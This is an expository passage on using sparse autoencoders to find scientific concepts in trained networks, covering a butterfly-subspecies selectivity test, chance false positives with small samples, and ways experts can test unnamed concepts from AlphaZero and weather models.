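The most direct test of a discovery method would be whether it finds something new, but nobody has known answers to check a new finding against. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead withheld known answers from the method and measured how many it recovered. They trained sparse autoencoders on an image model, DINOv3, and used people's labels only to evaluate the results.

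On photos of everyday scenes, the autoencoder had a reasonably good matching feature for 26% of the labelled kinds of object, compared with 8% for PCA. It still had no good feature for about three quarters of them, and it probably misses at least as large a share of the things nobody has labelled, since people tend to label what is conspicuous.

For biologists, the more relevant test used *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different subspecies mimic each other's wing patterns. The question was which traits tell two similar subspecies apart. For each of 16,384 features, the researchers took its highest activity in each photo and calculated

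selectivity = 2 |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

U is the number of pairs, with one photo from each subspecies, in which the photo from the first subspecies has the higher activity, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photos of each subspecies. If the photo from the first subspecies is higher in 90 of 100 pairs, selectivity is 0.8. The top-ranked features corresponded to traits that specialists already use to identify the subspecies.

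The ranking saves a biologist from looking through thousands of features, but it needs enough photos. With five photos of each subspecies, about 130 of 16,384 meaningless features would separate the subspecies perfectly by chance. With ten of each, the expected number falls to about 0.2. More photos don't help if the photos of one subspecies have a different background or lighting, and a biologist would have to notice the difference. Beattie and colleagues present this as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

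Related work on biological data includes a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues that extracts concepts from an epigenetics model. Such models learn from chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. A feature that separates patients from healthy people in such a model is a candidate biomarker, meaning a measurement that could help detect a disease. It may instead reflect age, treatment or how a hospital stored its samples. To rule these out, clinicians would need to define a measurement that works without the network and test it on new patients from other hospitals. A biologist's opinion that the feature makes sense is a reason to run that test but can't replace it.

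### Testing a concept that has no name

Experts can test a concept that has no name, though a name makes it easier to discuss. The grandmasters received only examples and had to find AlphaZero's move. Asking them to recognise the concept would be a more direct test. After studying some prototypes, a player could sort 20 new positions into those that fit the concept and those that don't. A player who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The two groups would have to match in obvious respects, such as the opening and the number of pieces, so that the player couldn't use those differences to sort them.

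Success would show that a person can perceive the pattern, while failure could mean that the pattern is either meaningless or real but imperceptible to people. The student networks in the AlphaZero study help distinguish these cases, because they can learn from prototypes that no human understands. A concept that a network can learn but a grandmaster can't may still be useful to a machine.

Neither kind of learning shows that the original network uses the concept. To test whether it does, an expert can predict what an intervention will do before anyone runs it. The expert doesn't need to name the concept. A meteorologist could write down that amplifying a certain feature will move rain towards the coast within a day, then check the forecast. Repeating the intervention on a copy of the network with random weights, and on a few unrelated features, provides a comparison.

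Single features often change from one autoencoder to the next, so an expert should check whether an unnamed feature has a counterpart in another autoencoder before spending a week on it. If it doesn't, it may be better to test a group of features.

The most convincing tests of a concept do not use the network. The correction to the WS4 nuclear model passed such a test, since anyone could apply it without knowing where it came from. A new butterfly trait would pass a similar test if biologists could measure it on the wings of new specimens and use it to tell the subspecies apart.

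### The pull of the familiar

Experts can name a feature only if they can connect it to something they know. If they ignore the rest, the published features will all be rediscoveries, and readers may conclude that the network thinks much as people do. Several of these studies carry some of this risk, because the heatwave and typhoon features got their names from famous events and the cyclone study could find only the attributes it started with.

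Reporting the failures shows readers how selective the examples are. McGrath and colleagues stated that most factors in the later layers had no explanation and put the factors online for others to examine. For a large dictionary, an expert could examine a random sample of features and report how many were recognisable. Readers who knew that 12 of 100 were recognisable would judge the two best examples very differently. The expert should also look at the raw examples before reading any automatic label, since one of the specialists in the DECODE study reversed some judgments after being swayed by labels.

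Schut and colleagues went further by using calculations to choose the concepts before any grandmaster saw them. Players could not reject a candidate at that stage because it didn't look like good chess, and the novelty filter favoured unfamiliar ones. However, strange candidates can also be meaningless. GraphCast's mesh features would puzzle a meteorologist who had never seen a diagram of the mesh, and only someone who knows how the network is built could dismiss them.
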